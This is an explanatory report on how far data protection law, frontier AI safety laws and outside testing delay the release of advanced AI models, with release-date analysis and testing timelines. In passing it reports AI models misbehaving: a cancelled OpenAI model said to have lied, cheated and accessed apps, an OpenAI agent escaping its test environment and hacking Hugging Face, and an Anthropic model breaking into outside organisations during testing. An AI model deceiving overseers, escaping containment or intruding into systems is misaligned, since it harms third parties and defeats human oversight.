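# Whether regulation and safety staff delay the release of advanced AI models, and by how much

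## How a frontier model reaches the public, and what counts as a delay

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. A few companies, called developers or labs, train these models and sell access to them through chat products, coding tools and programming interfaces. Before releasing a new model to customers, the developer tests it for dangerous abilities and decides whether the protections around it are good enough. Laws, government requests and objections from the company's own staff can add to this work or prolong it, which could delay the release. Whether they do in practice, and for how long, matters both to people who want slower AI development and to people who think safety rules already cause too much delay. Much of the evidence is indirect because companies seldom publish their target release dates.

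*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines "frontier" slightly differently, as highly capable models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. It advises regulators to assume that the next generation of leading models might qualify. The two definitions cover roughly the same few models, and safety checks concentrate on those.

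### The developers and their models

OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. Anthropic makes the Claude models, Google makes Gemini through its laboratory Google DeepMind, and xAI makes Grok. Meta trains large models too, as do Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, which often publish their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that anyone can download and run them. Several models from 2026 matter for the question of delay:

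- GPT-5.6 is a family of OpenAI models that includes GPT-5.6 Sol. It became generally available nearly two months before its successor, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model*.
- GPT-6 Astra is that successor, which OpenAI began to release on 3 September. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the launch, the company rated a model "Critical" for cybersecurity for the first time.
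- GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna followed later in September, as Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.
- GPT-6.1 Astra is a model that OpenAI decided in September not to release.
- GPT-6.2 Astra, for demanding professional work, and GPT-6.2 Sol, for everyday use, came out on 17 November, as Rojas (2026) described in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*.
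- Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 are Anthropic models that the public can use.
- Mythos is an Anthropic model that the company at first offered only on a restricted basis.

### From the training run to general release

Development starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word, or part of a word, across a very large body of text. This simple objective produces surprisingly broad abilities, as Anderljung and colleagues note, and nobody can reliably predict which dangerous abilities will appear. The company's leadership decides when a training run starts and how much computing capacity it gets. Testers can do little at this point because the model is unfinished.

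The developer then trains the model further, a stage called post-training. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good results. OpenAI's models learn at this stage to reason at length before they answer. Engineers save versions of the model, called checkpoints, during training, and the company can test one before training ends.

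The company still makes these decisions, but its own safety framework can constrain them. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which safeguards must be in place before it proceeds with a model that has dangerous capabilities. Safeguards limit misuse of a model or unauthorised action by it, and include monitoring, limits on access, and classifiers that detect harmful requests. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before deployment for a model with "High" capability. A model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development, regardless of release plans, and OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified those safeguards.

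Internal deployment, the use of a model by its developer's own staff and systems, usually comes before any customer sees it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that the most advanced systems will be used first inside the companies that build them.

*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) gives Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 as models that appear to have followed this path, and adds that a company may also keep a model to itself for the model's whole life. Staff use such models above all for AI research, with little outside oversight, as Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*

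The company alone normally decides when internal use begins, and safety checks can slow that too. OpenAI required Astra to pass new alignment tests, which check whether a model stays within its instructions and limits, before internal use. After a period of restricted use, staff could use it more widely as a coding agent. OpenAI also paused internal workloads that did not meet the new rules until they complied.

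Safety testing can start on a checkpoint, continue during internal use and finish just before launch. At OpenAI it begins with automated tests, whose results go in a report to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a capability threshold or ask for a "deep dive", which might involve expert attacks on the model or laboratory studies by an outside evaluator. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also judges the safeguards, and it can recommend deployment, more evaluation or stronger protections.

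The group only advises, and OpenAI's chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster" a release by withholding its view. The board can reverse the final decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can review it and require reports from the company's leadership. OpenAI (2025) has also said this committee has the authority to delay a release until the company resolves safety concerns. These rules date from April 2025, though OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that the framework remains the foundation of its approach.

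Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy left deployment decisions to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's board, the power to request outside review of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers, but this does not give the Trust control over launch dates.

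Once the company approves a launch, it can start with a limited release to selected customers. Astra went first to a set of organisations in an OpenAI access programme, with paying ChatGPT users and outside software developers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared this with Anthropic's handling of Mythos. The general release date is when any customer in a market can use the model. Some of the model's abilities may arrive later. OpenAI planned to open Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers and widen access afterwards. With GPT-6.2, however, OpenAI made both models available in its work product, coding tool and programming interface on the same day.

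### Five kinds of delay

People use the word "delay" for at least five different things, and a safety measure can cause one of them without causing the others.

1. Late release in one region. Customers in the European Union, say, wait for a model that Americans already use. This is the easiest delay to observe, because both release dates are public.
2. Late general release by one developer. The public waits everywhere, or only selected customers have access. The developer's staff may be using the model all the while.
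3. Late internal deployment. The company's own researchers get the model later than they would have, and so lose its help in building the next one.
4. Late training. A run starts late or stops for a time, as when OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks in the summer of 2026. Every later stage moves back as well, unless the company makes up the time.
5. Late arrival of a capability anywhere. The date that matters is the one on which some developer, in any country, first has a model that can do a given thing. One company's slowness changes this date only if no other company gets there first.

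The length of a delay can depend on which stage of deployment and which region is measured. In a hypothetical case, a developer finishes training a model on 1 March and gives it to its staff a week later, as planned. It had meant to release the model worldwide on 1 May, but extra safety tests push the American release to 1 June and a legal question pushes the European one to 1 August. American customers wait one month longer than planned and Europeans wait three, though training and internal deployment were on time. The next model may well arrive on schedule too, because staff have been using this one to help build it since March.

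Whether a late release gives society more time to prepare for stronger AI therefore depends partly on what happens inside the company in the meantime. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that companies' current choices about internal use determine which capabilities later reach the public, and that governments and the public can see little of that use. Loose use of the word "deploy" adds to the confusion. *AI Behind Closed Doors* notes that most of the definitions it examined could cover more than public or commercial release, and that some explicitly include internal use.

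### Late compared with what?

The length of a delay is the difference between two dates:

delay = actual date − counterfactual date

The length of a delay is the actual release date minus the counterfactual date, which is when the developer would have released the model without the rule, review or objection in question. The same calculation works for training, internal deployment or a capability, using the relevant dates instead of release dates. If a developer never releases a model, the delay can't be calculated this way, and one can only ask when customers got something comparable.

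A model's actual release date is usually on record, but the date it would otherwise have been released almost never is. The first reason is that companies keep their release plans private. Two days before the Astra launch, OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release "over the past several weeks" while it strengthened and tested protections. But it gave no original release date, so outsiders can't calculate the delay in days. Outsiders know that GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October only because the *Wall Street Journal* reported the cancelled plan, as Ray (2026) recounts in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

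Even a leaked plan is an imperfect guide to how long a safety review delayed a launch. Launches also slip because the model still makes too many mistakes, the company lacks the computing capacity to serve millions of users, or the marketing department wants a different week. If a model was going to be three weeks late anyway and a safety review ends five weeks after the planned date, the review has added two weeks, not five. Comparing the launch date with the plan can also understate the delay, because a company that knows it must spend a month on testing will include that month in its plan. It can then launch on schedule even though testing delayed the release by a month.

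The time between past releases is another possible measure of delay, though a rough one. Astra came nearly two months after GPT-5.6, and GPT-6.2 came about eleven weeks after Astra. The first interval does not look long, even though it includes the weeks of delay that OpenAI acknowledged. These intervals are more useful for judging the scale of a delay. When a company releases a leading model every two or three months, a four-week delay takes up between a third and a half of the time between models. OpenAI said in 2025 that advances in reasoning let it improve models with less training than before and so release them more often. As releases become more frequent, a review of fixed length takes up a larger share of the time between them.

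### Reviews that run beside other work

A review delays a model's release only if it finishes after all the other work needed for the release. While testers examine the model, other staff are building the product around it, fixing faults, writing documentation and preparing data centres. A four-week review may therefore delay the release by less than four weeks, or not at all.

A hypothetical model needs six weeks of product work and four weeks of outside testing before release. If both start on the same day, testing ends two weeks before the product work and doesn't delay the release. If the testers need the finished model, they can't start until the product work ends, so testing delays the release by four weeks. If testing starts halfway through the product work, the delay is one week.

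| Testing starts | Testing ends | Product work ends | Delay from testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of product work | Week 4 | Week 6 | None |
| After 3 weeks | Week 7 | Week 6 | 1 week |
| After 6 weeks | Week 10 | Week 6 | 4 weeks |

In general, if testing starts *s* weeks into the product work and takes *r* weeks, and the product work takes *w* weeks, the delay is *s* + *r* − *w* weeks, or zero if that is negative. Even when testing ends before the product work does, repairing a fault that the testers find can delay the release. In the first row of the table, a fault that takes two weeks to repair causes no delay, because the repair and the product work both end in week six. A fault that takes five weeks to repair delays the release by three weeks.

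Developers can do some testing early, but the results describe the version tested, which may differ from the one released. OpenAI's tests aim to approximate everything an attacker could extract from the version it intends to release, and an early checkpoint may be weaker than that version or behave differently. If training continues after a test, the company may have to repeat part of the test. Testing and the rest of development can also compete for the same engineers and computing capacity, in which case one slows the other even when both are scheduled at the same time.

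Early preparation affects the total delay more than the length of any one test. OpenAI plans to start building safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding, and it expects most releases to reuse existing safeguards. The first model to reach a new level of danger should therefore be delayed longer than the models that follow it.

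## Data protection law and late releases in the EU and UK

Customers in Europe have sometimes waited weeks or months for a model that Americans were already using. In June 2026 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, published *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a systematic count of such cases. It covers 375 releases of large language models (the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. About 11% of these releases came to the EU later than to the US or not at all, compared with 7% for the UK.

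The researchers attribute most of these cases to data protection law, which limits how organisations may use information about identifiable people. The study is therefore good evidence that regulation can hold back a model, but weak evidence about safety rules. A privacy regulator checks whether a company had the right to use someone's Facebook posts, and has no remit to assess whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

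### How the study counted delays

The researchers treated a model's American release date as the date it would have reached Europe if nothing had held it back. They then used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each late or missing release.

They found 68 cases and tentatively judged that regulation was the main cause of 56, though not necessarily the only one. Nine came mainly from other causes, including shortages of computing capacity, missing language support and products that weren't ready. The other three were in neither group.

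The 68 cases probably count a model twice if it came late to both the EU and the UK. Eleven per cent of 375 is about 41 and 7% is about 26, which add up to 67, within rounding of 68. If so, there were 750 possible late releases (375 in each of two markets), and regulation was the main cause of a late or missing release in 56 of them, or about 7.5%.

| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Releases late or missing, all four companies | 11% | 7% |
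| Approximate number of releases | 41 | 26 |
| Releases late or missing, Meta only | about 26% | about 15% |
| Longest wait for the top-ranked model | 71 days (web app only) | None |

Both headline percentages measure how often Europeans got a model late or not at all, and they count a short wait the same as a permanent absence. Calculating an average delay would require the length of every wait and a way to account for the models that never arrived.

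### Why privacy law can hold back a launch

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, and the UK kept it on similar terms after leaving the EU. Under the GDPR, a company generally doesn't need a regulator's approval before it launches a chatbot, but it does need a legal basis for using personal data. Training text contains a great deal of personal data, such as names, biographies and social media posts.

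According to Arnal (2025), in *AI at Risk in the EU*, only two of the available legal bases are much use for training AI: consent and "legitimate interest". Legitimate interest lets a company use data without consent when it needs the data for a lawful purpose and the rights of the people concerned don't outweigh that purpose. Developers can't realistically get consent from everyone whose name appears on the web, so they depend largely on regulators accepting legitimate interest. Arnal counts 46 authorities that could take different views on such questions: 27 national ones in the EU, 16 in the German states, and those of Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein.

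If a company trained a model unlawfully, offering it to customers might be unlawful too, so doubt about the training extends to the release. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, the lead regulator for several American technology companies with European headquarters in Dublin, asked the European Data Protection Board, where the national authorities coordinate, about this. The board replied in December 2024 with a general framework and left judgements on particular models to each authority.

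The board also said in that opinion that an authority may assess a model differently depending on who can use it. Members of the public could try many techniques for extracting personal data from an open model, while a model that only employees can use poses less of that risk. Privacy law can therefore restrict general release more than internal deployment, so a late release does not necessarily mean that the capability was late.

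An American company that faces these doubts can launch at home first and release in Europe once its lawyers are satisfied or a regulator has finished its enquiries. GovAI's researchers found that images, audio and live video seem to face greater barriers than text. For instance, OpenAI released its video generator Sora in late 2024, but it was still unavailable in the EU and UK the following January (Fortune, 2025).

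### Italy's 28-day block of ChatGPT

A regulator can also stop a service that is already running. On 20 March 2023, a data breach at OpenAI affected ChatGPT users' conversations and subscribers' payment information. On 30 March, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered the company to temporarily stop processing Italian users' data (Liguori and Foco, 2023, *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*). The Garante announced the block on 31 March. Its reasons included the lack of information for users, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*.

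On 12 April, Garante privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023) set out the regulator's conditions for lifting the block. OpenAI had to publish a notice explaining how it used personal data and let people object to that use, including people who had never used ChatGPT. It had to stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training and rely instead on consent or legitimate interest. It also had to ask users to declare that they were over 18. OpenAI met the 30 April deadline. ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023) reported that the service returned on 28 April, 28 days after the block began.

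The block was short partly because the Garante let OpenAI finish some of the required work after service resumed. OpenAI had until 15 May to run an information campaign and until 30 September to introduce an age verification system. If the Garante had required full age verification before lifting the block, Italians could have gone without ChatGPT for up to six months.

ChatGPT had been available for about four months when the block began, so comparing launch dates alone would miss this episode. The block showed other developers that a European authority could cut off a chatbot at short notice, which gave them a reason to settle privacy questions before launching.

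Fines have probably mattered less, because suddenly losing a national market is a more serious threat to a company of OpenAI's size than the €15 million fine the Garante imposed in November 2024. That fine was the only final enforcement decision in Europe about the period when generative AI first reached the public, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), although authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states also opened investigations into ChatGPT. The Court of Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) explains that the court decided the case on jurisdiction and never examined the alleged breaches.

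### One plan from Meta, two different waits

Much depends on how authorities apply the law, as a dispute over Meta's training data shows. In May 2024 Meta told users that it would train its Llama models on Facebook and Instagram posts going back to 2007 unless they opted out. On 6 June noyb, a privacy group led by the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems, complained to eleven national authorities. Eight days later, at the Irish regulator's request, Meta paused the plan across the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. It also paused the plan in the UK.

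Meta announced on 13 September that it would go ahead in the UK, three months after the pause began. It had made it easier for people to object and given them more time to do so, and the British regulator praised these changes without formally approving the plan. In the EU, the Irish regulator referred the matter to the European Data Protection Board, which issued its opinion on 17 December. Meta resumed training there in May 2025, about eleven months after it had stopped.

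The EU took some eight months longer than the UK, although the company, the original plan and the wording of the law were much the same in both places. Arnal, writing before Meta resumed, blamed the number of European authorities and the time they need to agree. Cross-Border Data Forum is more favourable to the regulators, noting that the pause led to clearer notices, easier objections, removal of identifying details from the data and filtering of the model's output. The extra months may have made some of these protections possible, but British users got an easier way to object in a quarter of the time.

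The pause kept European posts out of Meta's training data, but Meta could still train on other data. It released Llama 4, a series of models that handle both images and text, in April 2025, while the European pause was still in force. The release covered everywhere except Europe, according to TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*. European regulation may have kept Europeans from using the model, but Americans and Meta's own researchers still had access to it.

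The Irish regulator was more forceful with X, the social network whose posts xAI was using to train Grok. In August 2024 it asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order to halt the use of EU users' public posts. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended in September. A study of release dates would not detect this limit on training data unless a model also came out late.

### The 71-day wait for Claude 3 Opus

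Late releases have rarely kept Europeans from the best model available. GovAI's researchers checked this against the Epoch Capabilities Index, a ranking that combines models' results on many tests. The UK never had to wait for the top-ranked model. The EU waited once, for the web app of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which arrived 71 days after its American release in March 2024.

Software developers in the EU could still use Opus through Anthropic's programming interface from the same day as Americans. A European company could build the model into its own product, while ordinary users needed a VPN, which can disguise a user's location, to reach the chatbot. Euronews (2024) reported that the web app opened in the EU on 14 May, hours after OpenAI released a new version of ChatGPT.

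At OpenAI's pace of release in late 2026, a ten-week delay would mean Europeans got each model roughly when Americans got the next one.

The end of this delay is harder to explain than the end of the Italian block. When it launched Claude in Europe, Anthropic revised its privacy policy and made its Irish subsidiary legally responsible for the data of users in the EU, UK and Switzerland, according to the technology news site The Decoder. These changes are consistent with a delay for privacy compliance, but heise online's *Claude now also available in Europe* attributes that explanation to media reports, not to Anthropic.

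Canada, where the GDPR doesn't apply, also got Claude later than the US. When Anthropic announced the Canadian launch, the available models included Claude 3 Opus. The company was still small and might have opened one market at a time regardless of the law. But Canada has its own privacy laws, so the delay there could still have had a legal cause.

### Why Meta's releases were late more often

About 26% of Meta's releases were late or missing in the EU and about 15% in the UK, the highest rates among the four companies. The average for the other three must therefore be below 11% in the EU. If Meta made a quarter of the 375 releases, for example, the rate for the other three together would be about 6%:

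(11% − ¼ × 26%) ÷ ¾ = 6%

One likely reason is that Meta has wanted to train on posts from its own social networks, which brings it into direct conflict with privacy campaigners. Its long record of penalties also gives it good reason to be careful about new launches. According to the Irish regulator's 2023 annual report, that regulator accounted for 87% of GDPR fines across the EU, and most of these fell on Meta, as Arnal notes.

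Products built on models can arrive much later than the models themselves. TechRepublic reported that Meta's chatbots in WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram reached the EU 18 months after the US. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of search results, came nine months late and at first to only eight member states. Google's Bard chatbot and Gemini models also reached Europe late. Other laws may affect products like these, since a search engine or messaging app can raise competition as well as privacy questions.

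### How much of the delay regulation caused

The difference between the EU and the UK gives some support to GovAI's conclusion that regulation was the main cause. The two have similar laws on paper, but the EU had about fifteen more late or missing releases, which the researchers attribute to more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance. Language could also explain the gap, because a model that works well in English is ready for the UK as soon as it is ready for the US, but may need more work in French or Polish. The dispute over Meta's training data is stronger evidence of regulation's role, because language had little to do with how long each pause lasted.

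Public explanations for a late release aren't always reliable. A company that wants looser rules has a reason to blame the existing ones, and few companies want to disclose a shortage of computing capacity. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) attributed late products at Apple to the EU's Digital Markets Act, at OpenAI to the AI Act and at Meta to the GDPR. GovAI's researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any of the releases they studied.

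People also disagree about who is responsible when data protection law delays a release. John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, told Markeviciute (2026), in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, that he wants policymakers to consider late access when they design AI rules. The European Parliament was then considering a proposal to make data rules more workable for AI development. The consumer organisation BEUC and noyb object that developers should make products that respect users' safety and privacy in the first place. Their objection has some merit as an explanation of delays, because a company that starts its privacy work early may launch on time under the same law that delays a less prepared competitor.

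Measuring delay against the US release date can understate the effect of regulation. Suppose a developer spends three weeks removing personal data from its training material because of the GDPR, then launches everywhere on the same day. Customers worldwide have waited three weeks, but the comparison shows no delay.

The baseline can also make the effect look too large when a shortage of computing capacity would have delayed the European launch for part of that time anyway. All four companies in the study are American, so it doesn't cover the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose chatbot the Garante banned while the French and Spanish authorities only investigated it.

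### Fewer late releases since the early years

Late and missing releases generally became rarer over the eight years. In the first five months of 2026, every model the four companies released to the public reached the EU and UK on time. GovAI's researchers suggest that the companies have changed from research organisations into businesses, with compliance departments and more to gain from selling everywhere. Regulators have also made it clearer how the law applies to chatbots.

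Companies also need to do some of the work only once. OpenAI set up an Irish company in February 2024, which allowed it to deal mainly with the Irish regulator instead of with each national authority. Anthropic had an Irish subsidiary by the time it released the models that followed Claude 3 Opus. Companies can also reuse a privacy notice, or a form for objecting to the use of one's data, for many releases with small changes.

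The finding of no late releases in 2026 covers only models on general release. GPT-5.5 Cyber, GPT Rosalind and Claude Mythos went only to selected organisations, so the public had no access to them in either Europe or America. The researchers think that American national security concerns may now restrict Europeans' access to models more than European regulation does, since US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw both Mythos and its public model Fable.

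According to Figueiredo (2026), in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*, the researchers cautioned that the EU AI Act could yet reverse the decline. The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the EU could not enforce them until a year later, after the study's data end. In the meantime, companies kept releasing models in Europe. Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that major providers were doing so without meeting even a weakened standard for disclosing their training data.

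## Laws that require testing and disclosure but not approval

California, New York and the EU all have laws on the safety of frontier models, but none requires official approval before a launch. The developer assesses the risks, publishes or files certain documents and decides for itself whether to release the model. Such a law can still delay a release if the assessment takes longer than the other launch preparations, or if the company holds a model back for fear of a penalty. There is very little evidence so far that this has happened. Testing time is the requirement most likely to cause delay, because the EU's Code of Practice treats about four weeks as appropriate and outside testers have usually had less.

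### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first American law of its kind. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework. With each new model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risks and the role of outside evaluators.

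The report is due "before, or concurrently with" deployment, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A developer can therefore publish it when the model launches, and the system card that companies already issue at launch meets the requirement. Deployment means giving a model to a third party to use, so a limited release requires a report, but internal use and lending the model to an evaluator don't.

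The law does not require anyone in the state government to read the report before the launch, and it gives no official the power to stop a release. If a developer breaks the law, the Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

SB 53 could still delay a launch indirectly, because a large developer that breaks its own framework is liable for the same penalty. A company that has promised not to release a model until certain safeguards work now has a legal reason to keep that promise. But it can change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

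New York's RAISE Act has much the same rules on reports, and it can't have delayed anything yet because the amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027. It adds one condition before launch. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement lists details such as the company's addresses, owners and contacts, and the company must renew it every two years. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) puts the penalty for not filing at $1,000 a day. Filing should take a legal department very little time, but the state's financial regulator can write further rules under the act, a power California's agency mostly lacks.

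Legislators in both states took out the provisions that could have caused longer delays. The version of RAISE that passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm (Willkie, *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act*, 2025), but the 2026 amendment repealed that text. *Toward a Federal Framework*, in which the Washington think tank CSIS compares nine sets of rules, found that earlier drafts of both SB 53 and RAISE required outside evaluation. Under the final texts, companies only have to disclose whether they used it.

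The remaining requirements are close to what the leading companies were already doing. According to the preamble to SB 53, major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. A law adds no delay when it requires work that a company would have done anyway. The laws may also cover few models. CSIS, using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, counted three above the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in May 2026, although developers seldom publish their training compute and the true number could be higher.

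### The EU's rules and its Code of Practice

The AI Act has a lower threshold, 10²⁵ operations, above which it presumes that a model poses "systemic risk". CSIS's count suggests about eighteen models exceed it. Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act is vague about how to do this, but developers can sign the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that sets out one way to comply.

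The Code's safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, asks for more before launch than either American law:

- The developer must have confirmed its safety framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the EU market. This could delay a newcomer, but an established developer already has a framework.
- It must complete a full risk assessment, and may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. The developer makes this judgement itself.
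- It must bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find any after an early search.
- It must send the EU's AI Office a report on the model by launch day. If the office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send an interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later.

The extension exists to "facilitate the placing on the market of a model", according to the Code, apparently so that paperwork doesn't delay a launch. Testing is harder to postpone. The Code says evaluation teams should have enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests, and it gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods. Outside evaluators should also have adequate time. The 20-day figure is a benchmark with room for exceptions, so a company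 that allows 15 days has not automatically broken the law.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025; enforceable from August 2026 |
| Report on the model due | By launch | By launch | By launch, or up to 15 business days later |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
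| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3% of global turnover or €15 million |
| Can an authority stop a launch? | No | No | No approval needed, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |

### What the EU has done with its powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules by evaluating models, restricting access to them and fining their developers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Act lets the Commission request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company (European Commission, *Article 93*). Unlike a licensing system, the Act lets a launch go ahead if the Commission does nothing.

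The AI Office is publicly known to have used these powers once, and only to request information. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and an Anthropic model broke into three outside organisations during testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the AI Office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and sent both of them requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests covered security, monitoring and external evaluation.

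Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported on 6 December that the Commission was still assessing the replies. Formal investigations could open that month or in January. OpenAI had launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly five weeks after the requests became public, so the inquiry evidently didn't stop it from releasing a new model.

The Act's scope is also unclear. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether it covers a model that escapes during testing, because the Act exempts research. Stanciuc reported that people familiar with the Commission's plans had told Bloomberg the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment, but legal experts have disputed this. If the experts are right, the Commission will have little influence over a model until its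 developer puts it on the market, so its rules could delay general release but would do little to delay internal deployment.

An investigation could delay later models even without a formal order, since a company facing a fine of 3% of its turnover might test its next model for longer. But the AI Office may struggle to intervene quickly before a launch. When the Code came out in July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the office's AI safety unit to 100 people.

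### How long outside testers have had

Companies don't have to publish how long outsiders tested a model, and many don't. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists the testing periods that companies and evaluators had disclosed up to the release of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so individual figures could be wrong. The list also leaves out GPT-6 Astra and everything since, but it is still a useful guide to roughly how long the periods are.

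METR, a non-profit that tests what models can do on their own, spent three weeks on GPT-5 in the summer of 2025. This is the longest well-documented recent example of outside testing. METR had two weeks to test GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, tested two versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026.

Anthropic's outside testers have had even less time. The UK government's AI Security Institute had eight days to test Claude Opus 4.5 and three working days for Opus 4.6, while its American counterpart had about a week for each. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models, also had early access to Opus 4.6 but declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop. Anthropic released the model on 5 February 2026 without waiting for one.

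None of these periods measures the total time spent testing the model. The company's own teams may have started much earlier, and several outside groups can work at once. As miclchen also points out, a week of access doesn't always mean a week of work.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, according to people who had worked on the tests. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation, and that it still tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

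Up to that point, the published periods fit the newspaper's account. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 about seven months before its launch in March 2023, and outsiders had versions of GPT-4o for roughly two and a half months before launch. METR had seven days with GPT-4.5 in February 2025. But this comparison exaggerates the fall, because the earlier figures cover whole programmes with many testers, while the GPT-4.5 figure covers one organisation's access to one version. METR also had more time with later models, between two and three weeks for o3 and three weeks for GPT-5.

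OpenAI's explanation is plausible for tests that engineers can rerun on each new model. It is less plausible for new kinds of risk, because someone must first invent the tests. Apollo had this difficulty with Opus 4.6.

### What 20 business days would add

METR's three weeks on GPT-5 contained 15 business days, five fewer than the Code's 20. SecureBio's period contained six weekdays, 14 fewer than the Code's figure, and the UK institute's three days on Opus 4.6 were 17 fewer. If the extra testing came after all other work on the model, each added day would delay the release by a day.

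If the testing ran alongside other work, the delay would depend on how early the testers could start. METR received its first version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. Twenty business days of testing from 10 July would have ended on 6 August, one day before the launch, which would have left OpenAI no time to act on the results. METR gave OpenAI its preliminary findings on 1 August, six days before the launch. Keeping that six-day interval would have moved the release to 12 August, a delay of three business days.

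Apollo received its first version of Opus 4.6 on Saturday 24 January, 12 days before launch, so there was less time for testing. If the UK institute had started on the same version the following Monday, it would have completed 20 business days on 20 February. Anthropic could then have launched on 23 February, 12 business days later than it did. For GPT-5.5, 20 business days from the start of SecureBio's work would have ended on 29 April. The model came out that month, so the delay would have been between 0 and 14 business days, depending on the launch date.

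| Model and tester | Business days of testing | Delay if the extra testing came last | Delay if testing began at the first known access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, METR | 15 | 5 business days | None, or 3 with the same time to act on findings |
| GPT-5.5, SecureBio | 6 | 14 business days | 0 to 14 business days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, UK AI Security Institute | 3 | 17 business days | 12 business days |

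A badly prepared company could face a longer delay. As an example of searching early for evaluators, the Code describes a public call lasting 20 business days. A developer that started this search only after finishing the model, and then allowed 20 business days for testing, would wait eight weeks. A company with standing arrangements with evaluators would avoid the first four weeks.

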